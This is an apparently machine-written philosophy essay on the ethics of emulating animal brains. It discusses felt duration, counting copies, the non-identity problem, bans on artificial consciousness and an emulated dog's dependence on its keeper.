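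Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that where the length of an experience matters morally, we should count its length for the one who has it. This is plausible for emulations. An emulated dog with a sore paw, run ten times faster than another, would feel in one day all the pain the slower one felt in ten, and would end up with the same memories. Counting clock time instead would have strange results. A laboratory could make a painful experiment nine-tenths less bad just by buying a faster computer, and if the dog ran at 1/120th of normal speed, like the Fudan simulation, one minute of pain would count as two hours.

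The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that felt duration is what matters, arguing in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023) that no available account of it makes the idea plausible. If felt duration means how long an experience seems, boredom can lengthen it, but a headache isn't twice as bad because a dull lecture makes it seem twice as long. If it means the number of mental events, it is unclear why seeing and hearing more during a pain should make the pain worse.

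His doubts are a serious problem for comparisons between species. Rethink Priorities adjusted its welfare ranges using the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady, which is around 60 flashes a second for people and above 70 for dogs. But seeing faster flicker doesn't prove that a dog's whole mind runs faster. Jason Schukraft, who studied the question for the organisation, put the chance that this measure roughly tracks the speed of experience at only about 40 per cent.

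Comparing one emulation at two speeds avoids that problem, because every process in it speeds up by the same factor and we don't have to decide which one measures the dog's experience of time. Mogensen's argument still leaves some doubt about why felt duration matters, but the strange results of counting clock time seem worse, so it makes sense to count ten days of experience as ten days, however quickly the computer runs them.

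### A hundred copies of the same dog

Counting the 100 copies is fairly easy if their experiences differ. One might sleep while another has a stomach ache, and there is no more reason to count them as one dog than to count identical twins as one person. Copies begin to differ as soon as they receive different sensations or the software adds different random noise to their neurons. Philosophers disagree about how to count copies that stay exactly alike because they run the same program with the same inputs.

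Arnold Zuboff has argued that when two brains are in exactly the same state, only one experience occurs. On this view, 100 identical dogs with a sore paw suffer no more than one. Bostrom objected in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that if the universe is large enough, every possible pain already exists somewhere in it, so Zuboff's view would mean that hurting a dog never adds to the world's suffering. The view also implies that if each of the 100 dogs saw a speck of dust in a different place, one experience would become 100, even though their paws hurt no more than before.

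Counting every copy also raises problems. Engineers sometimes run the same calculation on three computers in case one fails. If an emulated dog in pain ran on such a system, it isn't obvious that three dogs would be suffering. Bostrom considered what would happen if someone gradually separated a brain's circuits into two parallel sets, and concluded that there could be a fractional number of identical experiences during the process. That is hard to picture, but otherwise there must be a point at which cutting one more wire creates a second sufferer.

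The answers to the two disputes change the total for the laboratory's day by a factor of up to 1,000.

| What counts as duration | Every copy counts | Identical copies count once |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced time | 1,000 dog-days | 10 dog-days |
| Clock time | 100 dog-days | 1 dog-day |

The right-hand column applies only if the copies never diverge. Scientists would have little reason to run an experiment that way, because 100 identical dogs would give the same result 100 times. A useful experiment would vary the drug, the dose or the surroundings. The copies would then have different experiences, and the laboratory would have to count them all, even on Zuboff's view.

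## Can it wrong an animal to bring it into existence as an emulation?

Whether creating an emulated dog wrongs it is a separate question from how well its life goes. Suppose a company makes an emulated dog whose hip always aches. The dog still enjoys food, play and companionship, and the good in its life outweighs the bad. Many people would say that the company had harmed the dog. Yet if the company had not made the emulation, the dog would not have existed, so it is unclear whom the company has made worse off.

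The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arises when a choice that seems to harm somebody also determines who will exist. Suppose a woman with a temporary illness wants a child. If she conceives now, the child will have a serious, incurable disability but a life worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a healthy child, but it will be a different child because it will come from a different egg and sperm. Most people think she should wait, although waiting would not benefit the child she would have had now.

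### Breeding a bulldog and copying one

The RSPCA, a British animal charity, says there is a moral responsibility to prevent the harm done by extreme breeding. In *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, Palmer (2012) shares the feeling that such breeding is wrong but finds it hard to say whom it harms. Her example is a pedigree English bulldog with a loving home and prompt veterinary care. The dog is very likely to develop bad hips and skin disease and may struggle to breathe. The studies Palmer cites suggest the dog will live 4.6 to 6.7 years. Even the healthiest English bulldogs tolerate exercise less well than other dogs, according to *Using the law to address harmful conformation in dogs* (2023). But a breeder who wanted a healthier puppy would have mated different parents and produced a different dog. If this bulldog's life is worth living, breeding her did not make her worse off.

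Palmer also imagines a breeder who notices that children soon tire of their pets. The breeder produces dogs that die of an untreatable disease at about two years old, and sells them to parents who would not otherwise have a dog. Each dog has a short life worth living, and no dog with a longer life would have existed in its place. Hardly anyone would approve, yet the breeder has made no dog worse off than it would otherwise have been.

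Choosing which dog to scan is like choosing which dogs to mate, because both determine which animal will exist. But emulation makes the puzzle easier in other ways. A bulldog has trouble breathing because of the shape of her skull, but an emulation copies her brain, so engineers could give the emulated bulldog a virtual body with clear airways. The company's dog might have an aching hip because of a few wrong numbers in the software. If the engineers could have corrected them before running the same scan, it is natural to say that the same dog would have existed without the pain. The company would then be more like a woman who injures her child by taking a drug during pregnancy than like the woman deciding when to conceive.

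Harm done after an animal is created is even easier to identify. Dorf on Law's *Animal Agriculture and the Non-Identity Problem* (2018) distinguishes harm that breeding builds into farm animals from harm they suffer later. A hen bred to lay far more eggs than her wild ancestors did could not have existed without that burden, but she could have lived outside a cramped cage. If the company learns how to fix the emulated dog's hip and doesn't do it, it harms a dog that already exists.

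The non-identity problem therefore applies to emulations mainly when nobody could have made that particular dog without the fault. For instance, the scan might be so poor that only a better scan of another dog would have avoided the pain. The problem also applies when the fault is the reason for making the emulation. A laboratory might, for example, choose a source animal with epilepsy to study seizures.

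### Is the emulation the same dog?

We have so far assumed that the emulation is a new animal. If it is instead a continuation of the source animal, its maker can harm it in the ordinary way, because the animal existed before the scan. Suppose a healthy dog, Rex, dies in the scanner and his emulation wakes up with a sore hip. If the emulation is Rex, the laboratory has given him a pain he would otherwise have avoided. If Rex had been about to die of cancer, the scan would be more like a risky operation that saved his life but left him with a limp.

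If the emulation is a new dog, the laboratory has killed one animal and created another, and must justify each act. If Rex was healthy, he has lost the rest of his life, and the new dog's happiness doesn't compensate him for that loss.

Philosophers who think an animal is a living organism will say Rex died in the scanner. Others think survival depends on the right causes connecting memories, habits and character over time, so on their view Rex might survive as software. Carboncopies says brain emulation rests on the assumption that this kind of continuity is possible, and it lists the "copy problem" among the ethical issues. If a laboratory runs two emulations from one scan, they can't both be Rex, because they would then be the same dog, yet one may be asleep while the other chases a ball. Parfit concluded from similar cases that strict identity matters less than psychological connection,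 which one individual can have to several successors.

The connection between Rex and his emulation also depends on the quality of the copy. An emulation that recognises Rex's owner and still dislikes the vacuum cleaner is plausibly Rex, but this is much less plausible if a bad scan lost most of his memories. The non-identity problem is therefore hardest to avoid when the emulation is in the worst condition. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, notes that people who would survive emulation could arrange protection for their emulated lives beforehand, but Rex can't do this even if he would survive.

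### Wrong without harm?

Some philosophers conclude that it isn't wrong to create an animal as long as its life is worth living, meaning its good states outweigh its bad ones. This rule forbids creating an emulated dog that is in agony all its life, but it allows a company to knowingly create one whose pleasures barely outweigh its pain, even when a little more work would have produced a healthy dog. Palmer finds this conclusion unsatisfactory, and that seems right.

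Elizabeth Harman proposes a different definition of harm, under which causing an animal pain, disease or early death harms it even if it could not have existed otherwise. She measures the harm by comparing the animal with a healthy member of its species. Palmer objects that if short-lived dogs became popular enough to be normal, breeding them would no longer count as harmful. For an emulation, the source animal in good health would be a more stable standard. A further problem is that, under this definition, creating any dog would harm it, because every dog will feel some pain and eventually die. We would still need to know when the good in a dog's life makes up for that harm.

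It may be simpler to say that an act can be wrong without harming anyone in particular. On this view, if a company could make either a dog with a sore hip or a different dog without one, it should make the healthy one because the world would then contain less suffering. Palmer calls such views impersonal and thinks they best explain what is wrong with breeding bulldogs. They also explain why it makes no moral difference whether a scientist breeds mice to develop cancer or gives healthy mice the same cancer with a drug. If only harm to individuals mattered, the scientist would have to justify giving the drug but not breeding the mice.

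An impersonal view has its own problem if it requires us to produce as much welfare as possible. On such a view, it would be right to create the two-year dogs if the alternative were no dogs at all. It would also be better to create 20,000 emulated dogs with a welfare of 1 each than 1,000 with a welfare of 10 each, because the totals are 20,000 and 10,000. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. The cost of food and homes limits the number of living dogs, but a keeper could make the extra emulations by copying a file.

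The fault might also lie in the maker's attitude. Someone who orders a dog that will die before it becomes inconvenient seems unwilling to accept what caring for an animal involves. Palmer takes this seriously but notes that the breeder could ask what is wrong with her attitude if no dog is worse off and the world contains more happiness. Palmer leaves the theoretical question open but still judges such breeding to be wrong. Her position seems right for emulation too, at least when the maker could have produced a healthier dog instead.

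### Is a happy life a reason to create a dog?

Many people think there is a strong reason not to conceive a child who would live in agony, but no duty to conceive one who would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Applied to emulations, it means that a company does nothing wrong by not creating a million contented dogs. It also means that no one has a duty to fill every available server with barely contented ones.

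The asymmetry is harder to defend when nobody knows how a life will go. Suppose an emulated dog has a 90 per cent chance of a life worth +100 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth −50. Its expected welfare is 90 − 5 = 85. But if the possible happiness gives no reason to create the dog, only the −5 counts, and the company should never take the risk. The same reasoning would rule out having children. A more believable version lets the chance of a good life offset the risk of a bad one without creating a duty to have the child or make the dog.

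An older dispute is about whether giving an animal life justifies what people then do to it. In the 1890s, Leslie Stephen remarked that the pig had a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since there would be no pigs without that demand. The vegetarian writer Henry Salt called this the "logic of the larder" and replied that an animal that doesn't exist has no interest in being born. A company could use Stephen's argument to defend experiments on emulated dogs that it would not otherwise have made.

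Even if existence benefits the dogs, the argument fails because a keeper can refrain from hurting a running dog without ending its existence. Parents who had a child only to work in the family shop would not gain the right to beat the child for working slowly. The dog's happy life may help to justify making it, but anything painful the company does to it afterwards needs its own justification.

David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that creating any sentient being harms it. He compares existing with never existing:

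| | The dog exists | The dog never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Absence is not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing has the advantage of avoiding pain and no disadvantage, because nobody is deprived of pleasure. He concludes that it would be better never to exist even if life contained only a little pain. Most critics dispute this comparison of pain and pleasure. If the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody to enjoy it, it is unclear why the absence of pleasure can't be bad when there is nobody to miss it. Anyone who accepts Benatar's argument should oppose creating puppies and children as well as emulated dogs, so it gives no special reason to worry about emulations.

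### Basl's presumption against creation

Most of the special worry about artificial minds concerns how people would treat them. In *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, Basl (2013) holds that scientists would not wrong an artificial mind by creating it, as long as they treated it as its moral status required. But he thinks there is a moral reason not to create such minds when there is enough risk both that they will be moral patients and that people will mistreat them.

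Basl gives the example of researchers who put human stem cells into the brains of guppies, hoping to make these small fish more useful for studying Parkinson's disease. They plan to look after the fish as they would any other guppies. If the experiment works, though, the guppies may have minds much more like ours and need far better care. The researchers would then have created a duty to provide care they hadn't planned for.

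Basl admits that nobody can say how likely a project is to produce a conscious being, but he thinks we should assume the chance is fairly high until there is evidence otherwise, because researchers choose methods that they expect to work. Mistreatment is easier to predict, because artificial minds lack the oversight that protects laboratory animals. Their makers might also not notice that they were conscious or know what was good for them. In another of Basl's examples, this could happen with programs that mutate and reproduce according to how well they solve problems that scientists have designed to encourage consciousness.

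He concludes that there is a presumption against creating artificial minds with capacities like those of mammals, birds or humans, and describes three ways to override it:

- Researchers find that their project is very unlikely to produce a moral patient.
- They take enough care to learn what the new being needs and to provide it.
- The research is so valuable that it justifies the harm.

How easily the last condition is met depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian could ignore an artificial mind's interests if that produced the most good overall, while a Kantian would require a much stronger justification. The presumption is modest, but it requires the laboratory to show that one of these exceptions applies before it switches the emulation on.

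### Suffering that nobody notices

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, goes beyond a presumption and calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He fears a second "explosion of negative phenomenology" (experiences that a being would avoid if it could), after the one that evolution caused in animals. We can't calculate the risk because we have no good theory of consciousness or of suffering outside biology. Metzinger thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it, especially as machines might suffer in ways we could neither imagine nor detect. He would fund research on suffering in the meantime and use the results to decide whether to lift, refine or extend the ban.

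He proposes four conditions that a being must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, it must have a conscious model of itself, some of its states must feel bad, and it must experience those states as simply real, unaware that they are representations produced by its own mind. Blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. The designer of a new artificial mind might be able to do that, but someone copying a dog has less freedom, because a faithful copy would presumably meet all four conditions and removing one would make the copy less faithful. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) makes the related point that a system built to have states it wants to escape already has the critical ingredient of suffering.

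Beckers (2018), in *AAAI*, argues for a ban on developing conscious AI, starting from assumptions that many AI researchers already make. If machines could be far more intelligent than people and could also suffer, Beckers sees no reason to think their suffering couldn't go far beyond human levels too. Copying the machines and running them faster could multiply the suffering further. Laws against cruelty wouldn't be enough, because a bug could cause billions of machines to suffer before anyone knew.

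Beckers rejects three possible replies. The first is that other human projects also risk terrible suffering, but we could avoid this risk with certainty by not building conscious machines. The second is that artificial pleasure might balance the suffering, but most people think preventing suffering matters more than creating pleasure. Few would press a button that had an equal chance of breaking one stranger's leg and healing another's. The third is that conscious machines would benefit humanity, but the benefits are uncertain, and people might flourish just as well without them.

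Chomanski says that these arguments cover brain emulations because they apply to every method of creating artificial consciousness. They do, but not equally strongly. Beckers's assumption about suffering far beyond human limits is much less plausible for a faithful copy of a dog, whose pain should stay roughly within a dog's range. Beckers mentions that the argument's principle of counting everyone's suffering equally might extend to some animals, but the assumptions would first have to be restated for them.

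What vets know about dogs would also apply to an accurate emulation of one, whereas Basl's scientists would have no comparable knowledge of their evolved programs. Metzinger himself thinks that research on the human brain lets us draw reasonable conclusions about many animals. Basl's requirement of adequate care should therefore be easier to meet for an emulated dog than for a newly designed mind.

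On the other hand, an emulated dog is more likely to be sentient than a newly designed mind. Suppose a newly designed mind has a 1 per cent chance of being sentient and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance of suffering unnoticed. The risk of unnoticed suffering is then 0.5 per cent. If an emulated dog has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and, if it is, a 20 per cent chance of suffering unnoticed, the risk is 2 per cent, four times higher. These numbers are invented, but they show why knowing what a dog needs doesn't by itself make copying one safer than designing a new mind. That knowledge also helps less if the copy is faulty.

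If an emulation is a good copy, the case for care is therefore stronger than the case for a complete ban. Metzinger's argument is stronger against making the first emulations, when nobody would yet know whether they were good copies.

### The damaged first dogs

The first dog emulation would probably work badly. If the modellers set the simulated brain's inhibition too low, the dog might have one seizure after another. Errors in the signals from its virtual body could make it feel constantly sick, or itch in a place it couldn't scratch. Sandberg warned in Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged human emulations "we have a duty to take care of". He added that researchers might not be allowed to switch them off, and he was unsure whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version.

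A new technique can take many attempts, as dog cloning did. To produce the first cloned dog, born in 2005, a team at Seoul National University transferred 1,095 embryos into 123 surrogate mothers. Two puppies were born alive, and one of them died of pneumonia after three weeks. Nearly all the failures were embryos that never developed far enough to feel anything, whereas a failed dog emulation would copy an adult brain and might be able to suffer as soon as it started running.

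Suppose a laboratory makes 20 damaged dogs with a welfare of −50 each and then 200 healthy ones with a welfare of +20 each. Total welfare is 4,000 − 1,000 = 3,000, so the project is acceptable on an impersonal view that adds up welfare. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry would not count the happy dogs as a reason to begin. The laboratory would have to justify the project by the suffering it prevented, for example by replacing painful experiments on living dogs. That benefit could be large, and it is the best argument for accepting some failures.

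It still wouldn't help the 20 dogs, whose lives were not worth living. The non-identity defence doesn't excuse the laboratory here, because it depends on the animal having a life worth living. Regan would object to sacrificing the dogs for others, while DeGrazia and Millum might allow it for a great enough benefit, since they give animals weaker rights than they give persons. Either way, later successes are a poor excuse for suffering that the laboratory could have avoided while still achieving them.

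Researchers could avoid some of an emulated dog's distress by first testing the model one brain region at a time against recordings from living dogs. They could then run the whole brain for a few seconds in a state resembling deep anaesthesia, and wake it only if its activity looked normal. If an emulation woke in distress, they could pause it, repair the fault and resume the same dog, which might then live well enough to make up for a bad first hour. If they instead restarted from the original scan, the new run would have no memory of that hour, and the distressed dog would not benefit if the new run went well.

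A laboratory that rushes to create an emulated dog is like the woman who won't wait three months. If its scanner is poor, it could wait for a better one and then scan a different dog. If the scan is good but the model is poor, rushing is even harder to justify, because the same dog could be woken years later, when the software works. A stored scan feels nothing and doesn't age in the meantime.

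## Does an emulated animal's dependence on its keeper make creating it wrong?

Even a healthy emulated dog would need its keeper for everything. It could eat only what somebody had programmed into its world, and its emulation would stop if nobody paid for the electricity. Chomanski asks whether this dependence is itself a reason not to create such a dog. He assumes that keepers can prevent needless suffering and can tell when an emulation is in pain, which separates the question from the fear of hidden suffering. He thinks we should still worry about making a being as much at other people's mercy as a very small child.

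### Degrees of vulnerability

Chomanski borrows a definition from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One being, B, is vulnerable to another, A, when:

1. B lacks something it needs in order to flourish,
2. B can get it only from A, and
3. A is free to withhold it.

A dog shut in a flat with an empty water bowl is vulnerable to its owner in this sense. The definition is all or nothing, so Chomanski turns each condition into a matter of degree. The dog is less vulnerable if a neighbour also has a key, if it lacks only a favourite toy, or if its owner would face prosecution for letting it go thirsty. Extra helpers reduce an animal's vulnerability only if they act independently, so ten technicians who all follow one manager's orders reduce it little more than one would.

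The table applies these scales to four cases.

| | Who else could meet its needs | What it could lose | How free the keeper is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dog | Neighbours, vets, shelters | Food, health, company | Cruelty laws and onlookers set limits |
| Laboratory dog | Other staff, sometimes a rehoming charity | The same | Welfare rules set limits, but an approved experiment may allow pain |
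| Emulated dog | Only people with access to the system | The same, plus its memories, moods and surroundings | Almost completely free, without new laws |
| Emulated human adult | Only people with access, though it could ask outsiders for help | All of that, plus control over its own plans | Almost completely free, unless it can protest or bargain |

Sandberg points out that anybody with access to the computer can erase an emulation or change its mental states, that its survival depends on hardware it may not control, and that someone could copy it without leaving a trace. It is therefore vulnerable to hackers and technicians as well as to its official keeper. Nobody outside the system would notice that an emulated dog was being mistreated, whereas a neighbour may hear a beaten dog or see it limping.

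Vrousalis's definition fits neglect better than abuse. It describes someone who withholds a thing the dog needs, whereas most of the dangers Sandberg lists come from people who interfere. We could say that the dog needs to be left alone, and that only people with access can leave it alone. But then extra people stop being a safeguard. If ten people can log in, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of forgetting to feed the dog, it will almost never go hungry. If each has a 1 per cent chance of tormenting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will is

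1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

The safest arrangement would let many people check on the dog and feed it, but very few people change its code.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza compare the keeper of a simulated world to a god. The keeper could adjust a creature's personality, send it disasters, bring it back from the dead or undo its past by restoring an earlier saved version. They conclude that the keeper would also have "the obligations of a god".

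The keeper of an emulated animal will find it much harder to blame its suffering on bad luck, because someone designed its surroundings. The owner of a living dog isn't to blame for a thunderstorm, but if a storm terrifies an emulated dog in a virtual garden, someone chose to include storms. Theologians have long tried to explain why a good god would allow suffering, often by saying that it makes free will possible or builds character. Those explanations do little to excuse a dog's keeper, since suffering from fleas, for example, doesn't improve a dog's character.

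The comparison does exaggerate how much a keeper could help. Deleting an emulated dog takes one command, but calming a frightened one by editing its brain would require knowing which settings to change among more than two billion neurons. A keeper would have much more power to harm the dog than to improve its life, so the duty would mostly be to provide ordinary care and avoid doing things whose effects nobody understands. A robot body would also reduce the keeper's responsibility for the dog's surroundings, because the dog would then live in the same physical world as everyone else.

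### Balthasar and the strays

Chomanski compares emulation with imaginary cases in which almost everyone would give the same answer. In one, a genie offers to turn a frozen human embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also put an undetectable device in the child's body that lets a man called Balthasar alter the child's mood, intelligence and personality, or kill the child, by pressing a button.

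Suppose everybody in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it would then be permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it, since there is no risk that he will abuse his power. If people there were instead selfish and enjoyed making others suffer, accepting would clearly be wrong, and appointing inspectors wouldn't help, because the inspectors would be just as cruel. Real people fall somewhere in between. Balthasar probably wouldn't go out of his way to hurt the child, but he might neglect it when its interests conflicted with his own, or fail to understand what it needed.

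The device is the same in all these worlds, so the child's vulnerability alone can't make the offer wrong. Whether the offer is wrong depends on how people are likely to behave.

Chomanski then considers emulated cats and dogs, using a case he calls STRAYS. All the stray kittens and puppies in your city have a condition that will kill them before their nervous systems can register anything as pleasant or unpleasant. Nothing in their lives so far has been good or bad for them. A genie offers to save them by placing them as pets with willing families, which is the only way to keep them alive.

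Chomanski thinks you may obviously accept in the ideal world, because every family will treat its animal justly. In the hellish world you must refuse, because the families would torment the animals for fun. In the real world the answer depends on whether laws and incentives give people selfish reasons to protect the animals. The better those protections work, the more justified you are in accepting. He concludes that the same is true of emulations, so whether someone may create an emulated dog depends on what others can be expected to do with their power over it.

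This is a sensible way to think about dependence. It explains why a shelter can give a puppy to one family and refuse another, even though the puppy would be equally helpless in both homes. But STRAYS differs from emulation in ways that make creating an emulated dog look easier to justify than it is.

### Rescuing a puppy and making one

A reader might approve of the genie's offer only because it saves stray kittens that already exist and would otherwise die. But no emulated dog loses anything if a laboratory decides not to make it.

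Chomanski could answer that this is why his strays have never felt anything. On McMahan's view, a kitten with no mental life yet has almost no interest in surviving, because it has no psychological links to the cat it would become. Saving it would then be much like creating a new cat. This is a good answer if one accepts McMahan's view, but many readers will still picture a rescue, and their approval of the offer may depend on that picture.

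If the genie instead made puppies out of sand and gave them to the same families, the story would no longer involve a rescue. Creating them would still seem permissible in the ideal world, since each puppy would get a good life and nobody would mistreat it. Chomanski's conclusion about the ideal world therefore doesn't depend on the strays already existing.

The difference matters more in the real world. Suppose 1 family in 20 would be cruel. A shelter with a dying litter might reasonably take that risk, because the puppies have no better option. The genie could leave the sand alone, and no puppy would be worse off. Someone creating an animal therefore needs stronger evidence that people will treat it well than someone saving an existing one. If Chomanski treats saving the strays as a form of creation, he should accept the stricter standard for them too.

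An emulation is also made from a source animal, which present scanning methods would kill. In a closer version of the story, the genie would kill a healthy adult dog to make the puppies. Far fewer people would call that obviously permissible, even in a world of perfectly just pet owners. Scanning the animal without harming it, or after it died naturally, would avoid this objection.

STRAYS also differs in leaving out Balthasar's device. The kittens and puppies go to ordinary homes, where they are only as vulnerable as other pets. An emulated dog would be as unable to complain as a puppy and as easy to control as Balthasar's child. Putting the device in a puppy wouldn't change the answer in the ideal or the hellish world, but it would make the real world more worrying. An owner who now shouts at a barking dog might use the device to make the dog too listless to bark, and think this was kind.

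Finally, the willing families want their animals for company, whereas most scientists who want to emulate a dog want to experiment on it. Some of those experiments would make the dog ill, so a well-meaning scientist can have reasons to hurt it that a well-meaning family doesn't.

### Good keepers who don't know enough

Perfectly just people can still fail an animal if they don't know that it is suffering. In Chomanski's ideal world, people always act justly, and he has already assumed that they can tell when an emulation suffers. If they couldn't tell, a kind keeper might leave an emulated dog in pain for years.

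Let *k* be the chance that a keeper notices a need and *m* the chance that they act on it once they have noticed. The chance that the need goes unmet is

1 − *k* × *m*.

Perfectly just keepers would act on every need they noticed, but if they noticed only four in five, a fifth of an emulated dog's needs would still go unmet. If they acted on only nine in ten of the needs they noticed, the unmet share would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28 per cent. Making these keepers perfectly just would reduce it to 20 per cent, while giving them perfect knowledge of the dog's needs would reduce it to 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but well-meaning laboratory staff could plausibly miss the dog's needs more often than they ignore the ones they notice.

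Chomanski could reply that he set ignorance aside deliberately, to see whether vulnerability would still be a problem without it. He later admits that real keepers may be too ignorant to help, and that consciousness would be even harder to detect in an emulated animal than in an emulated person. He could add that people who care about an animal try harder to find out what it needs, so better motives would raise *k* as well as *m*. These points are fair, but they mean his conclusion needs a second condition. Dependence is no obstacle to creating an emulated dog if the people with power over it will treat it justly and know enough to do so.

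### How close to ideal is close enough?

Chomanski says creating emulations becomes more justified as the world gets closer to the ideal, but he doesn't say how close it has to get. So two people who agree on exactly how keepers would behave could still disagree about whether it is wrong to make an emulated dog.

He could answer that most decisions about vulnerable beings are like this. Animal shelters have no formula for a good enough home. They turn away people with a record of cruelty, but they don't require new owners to be perfect. A laboratory could aim for the same standard by creating an emulated dog only if the dog's prospects were at least as good as those of a puppy from a careful shelter. That would be a reasonable starting point, although it assumes that the shelter's standard is high enough for animals that don't yet exist.

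Shelters also mostly judge one home at a time, which would be unsafe for animals that can be copied. Suppose that 1,000 people obtain the file for an emulated dog. Of these, 999 are kind and run one dog each, while the last is cruel and runs 10,000. The cruel keeper then has 91 per cent of the 10,999 emulated dogs, although 99.9 per cent of keepers are kind. Because software is easy to copy, the behaviour of the worst person who gets the file can matter more than that of everyone else. A laboratory that couldn't keep its file secure would therefore have to consider how strangers might treat the dogs, as well as how its own staff would.

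The keeper would also have to consider who might take over later. An emulated dog could outlast its first keeper by decades, and a bankrupt company might sell the dog along with its servers. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, faced a milder version of this problem. Sony stopped making the original Aibo in 2006 and closed its repair service in 2014, after which some owners relied on retired engineers who took spare parts from broken robots. An Aibo presumably felt nothing when its joints failed, but an emulated dog might suffer if its care lapsed, so its keeper would need a more reliable plan than a promise from the current director.

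### Is lifelong dependence bad for a dog?

Chomanski thinks dependence is bad in itself for a human adult, not only because of what it lets other people do. Philosophers disagree about whether being so vulnerable is good or bad for children, but he thinks we can accept that, other things being equal, it would be bad for an adult to remain that vulnerable indefinitely.

Love and friendship make adults vulnerable too, and most people are glad to have them. Chomanski points out that people usually choose these relationships and can stay alive without them. Airline passengers do depend on the pilot to stay alive, but they chose to board. An emulated adult would depend on its keeper for survival without ever having agreed to that dependence.

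It is less clear that the same is true of dogs. Dogs never agree to be pets, and they don't grow up to manage their own affairs. A human adult who can't leave, earn a living or refuse an order is kept from using abilities that a dog never had.

Another explanation of why dependence is bad comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which Philip Pettit has done much to revive. Republicans in this sense hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time and nobody could stop him. They would object to Balthasar's power over the child even in the ideal world, where he never misuses it. Chomanski could reply that a perfectly just Balthasar would throw away the controls, or that a decent life with this drawback is better than no life at all.

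The republican objection is weaker for a dog. Domination may be bad partly because of what it does to people who understand their position. A slave knows what the master could do and may spend a lifetime flattering him to prevent it. A dog can be nervous of a bad-tempered owner, but an emulated dog with a gentle keeper wouldn't know that the keeper could delete it, so this part of the objection wouldn't apply.

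Dogs seem to care about controlling what happens to them from moment to moment, as Seligman and Maier's shock experiment suggests. An emulated dog that chose where to sleep, when to eat and which visitor to approach might lose very little by depending on its keeper. A dog that lived in an empty virtual room, where software switched off its hunger twice a day, would lose a great deal even if it never felt pain.

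The law professors Gary Francione and Anna Charlton would object to both lives. In *The Case Against Pets* (2016), they argue that we have bred dogs and cats to depend on us for everything, and that unlike children, these animals never outgrow their dependence. The law also treats pets as property, so owners can decide how little weight to give their animals' interests. Francione and Charlton love the rescued dogs they live with and think we should care for the pets that already exist, but they want breeding to end. They would not let the last two dogs in the world breed, even if every puppy was certain to have a loving home.

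STRAYS can't refute this position, because Francione and Charlton support rescuing strays. They object to creating more dependent animals, which is what the maker of an emulated dog would do. Chomanski doesn't say whether owning pets is permissible in the real world, but if it isn't, he counts ownership itself as a form of abuse. In the ideal world he sees no problem with ownership, because just owners would let their emulated animals roam as freely as the hardware and programming allowed. That answers the objection to ownership but not the one to dependence, since an animal that roams a virtual forest all day still relies on its keeper to keep the forest running.

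Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka answer the complaint about dependence in *Zoopolis* (2011). They point out that everyone depends on others, some people much more than most, and that we don't think a disabled person's life lacks dignity because they need help. The way others respond to dependence can be undignified. Someone who despises dependence sees a dog pawing at its bowl as servile, while someone without that contempt sees an animal that knows what it wants and how to ask for it. Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that people wronged animals by domesticating them, but they don't think the remedy is to let domesticated animals die out. They want people to treat these animals as fellow citizens, with a right to care and some say in how they live.

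Donaldson and Kymlicka have the better argument about dependence itself. It is hard to see what is wrong with the life of a healthy, affectionate dog guaranteed a good home, unless we assume that only independent lives are worth having. Francione and Charlton are more convincing about property, because an owner who can legally put a low value on a dog's interests sometimes will. But that is an objection to how the law lets people treat dogs, and the law could change.

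Defending dependent lives doesn't give anyone a reason to create new ones. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue partly that dogs already belong to a society they share with people, and that ending their kind would take a great deal of confinement or sterilisation. No emulated dogs exist yet, so deciding not to make any would restrict nobody. The pair's idea of citizenship would also be hard to extend to a dog that lived alone on a laboratory's server.

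Living dogs are less dependent than the argument about pets suggests. Raymond and Lorna Coppinger argue in *What Is a Dog?* (2016) that most of the world's dogs are not pets in the Western sense. They wander around villages and rubbish dumps, find much of their own food and choose their own mates. Many die young, but a dog whose owner abandons it has some chance of surviving this way. An emulated dog would have no such chance, and its dependence would come from the technology rather than from being a dog. This weakens any defence that emulated dogs would be no worse off than pets.

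In *Animal Vulnerability and its Ethical Implications* (2019), Angela Martin argues that all sentient animals are vulnerable because things can go badly for them, but that some are particularly vulnerable, and need special protection, because others are likely to give their interests less consideration than they deserve. A hen on a large farm may have 20 workers who could each fill her water trough, so by Vrousalis's test she is not very vulnerable to any one of them. On Martin's view she is particularly vulnerable, because they all work in a system in which her interests count for very little.

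An emulated dog could be in the same position if everyone with access to it thought of it as a program. In that case, adding keepers wouldn't help much. Martin's account supports Chomanski's view that we should worry most about how others will treat a dependent animal, but it also shows that we can't predict that treatment just by counting the people who could help.

### What people did with the fly

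An early example of how the public treats copied nervous systems came in September 2026, after Janelia and Google released a map of the male fruit fly's nervous system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, software engineers were demonstrating flies that played Doom and Super Mario 64 by the following Monday. Webb's *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) put the number of demonstrations in the hundreds by 26 September. Interia's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty* reported more than ten thousand downloads a day from FlyWire Codex, a site that hosts fly brain maps.

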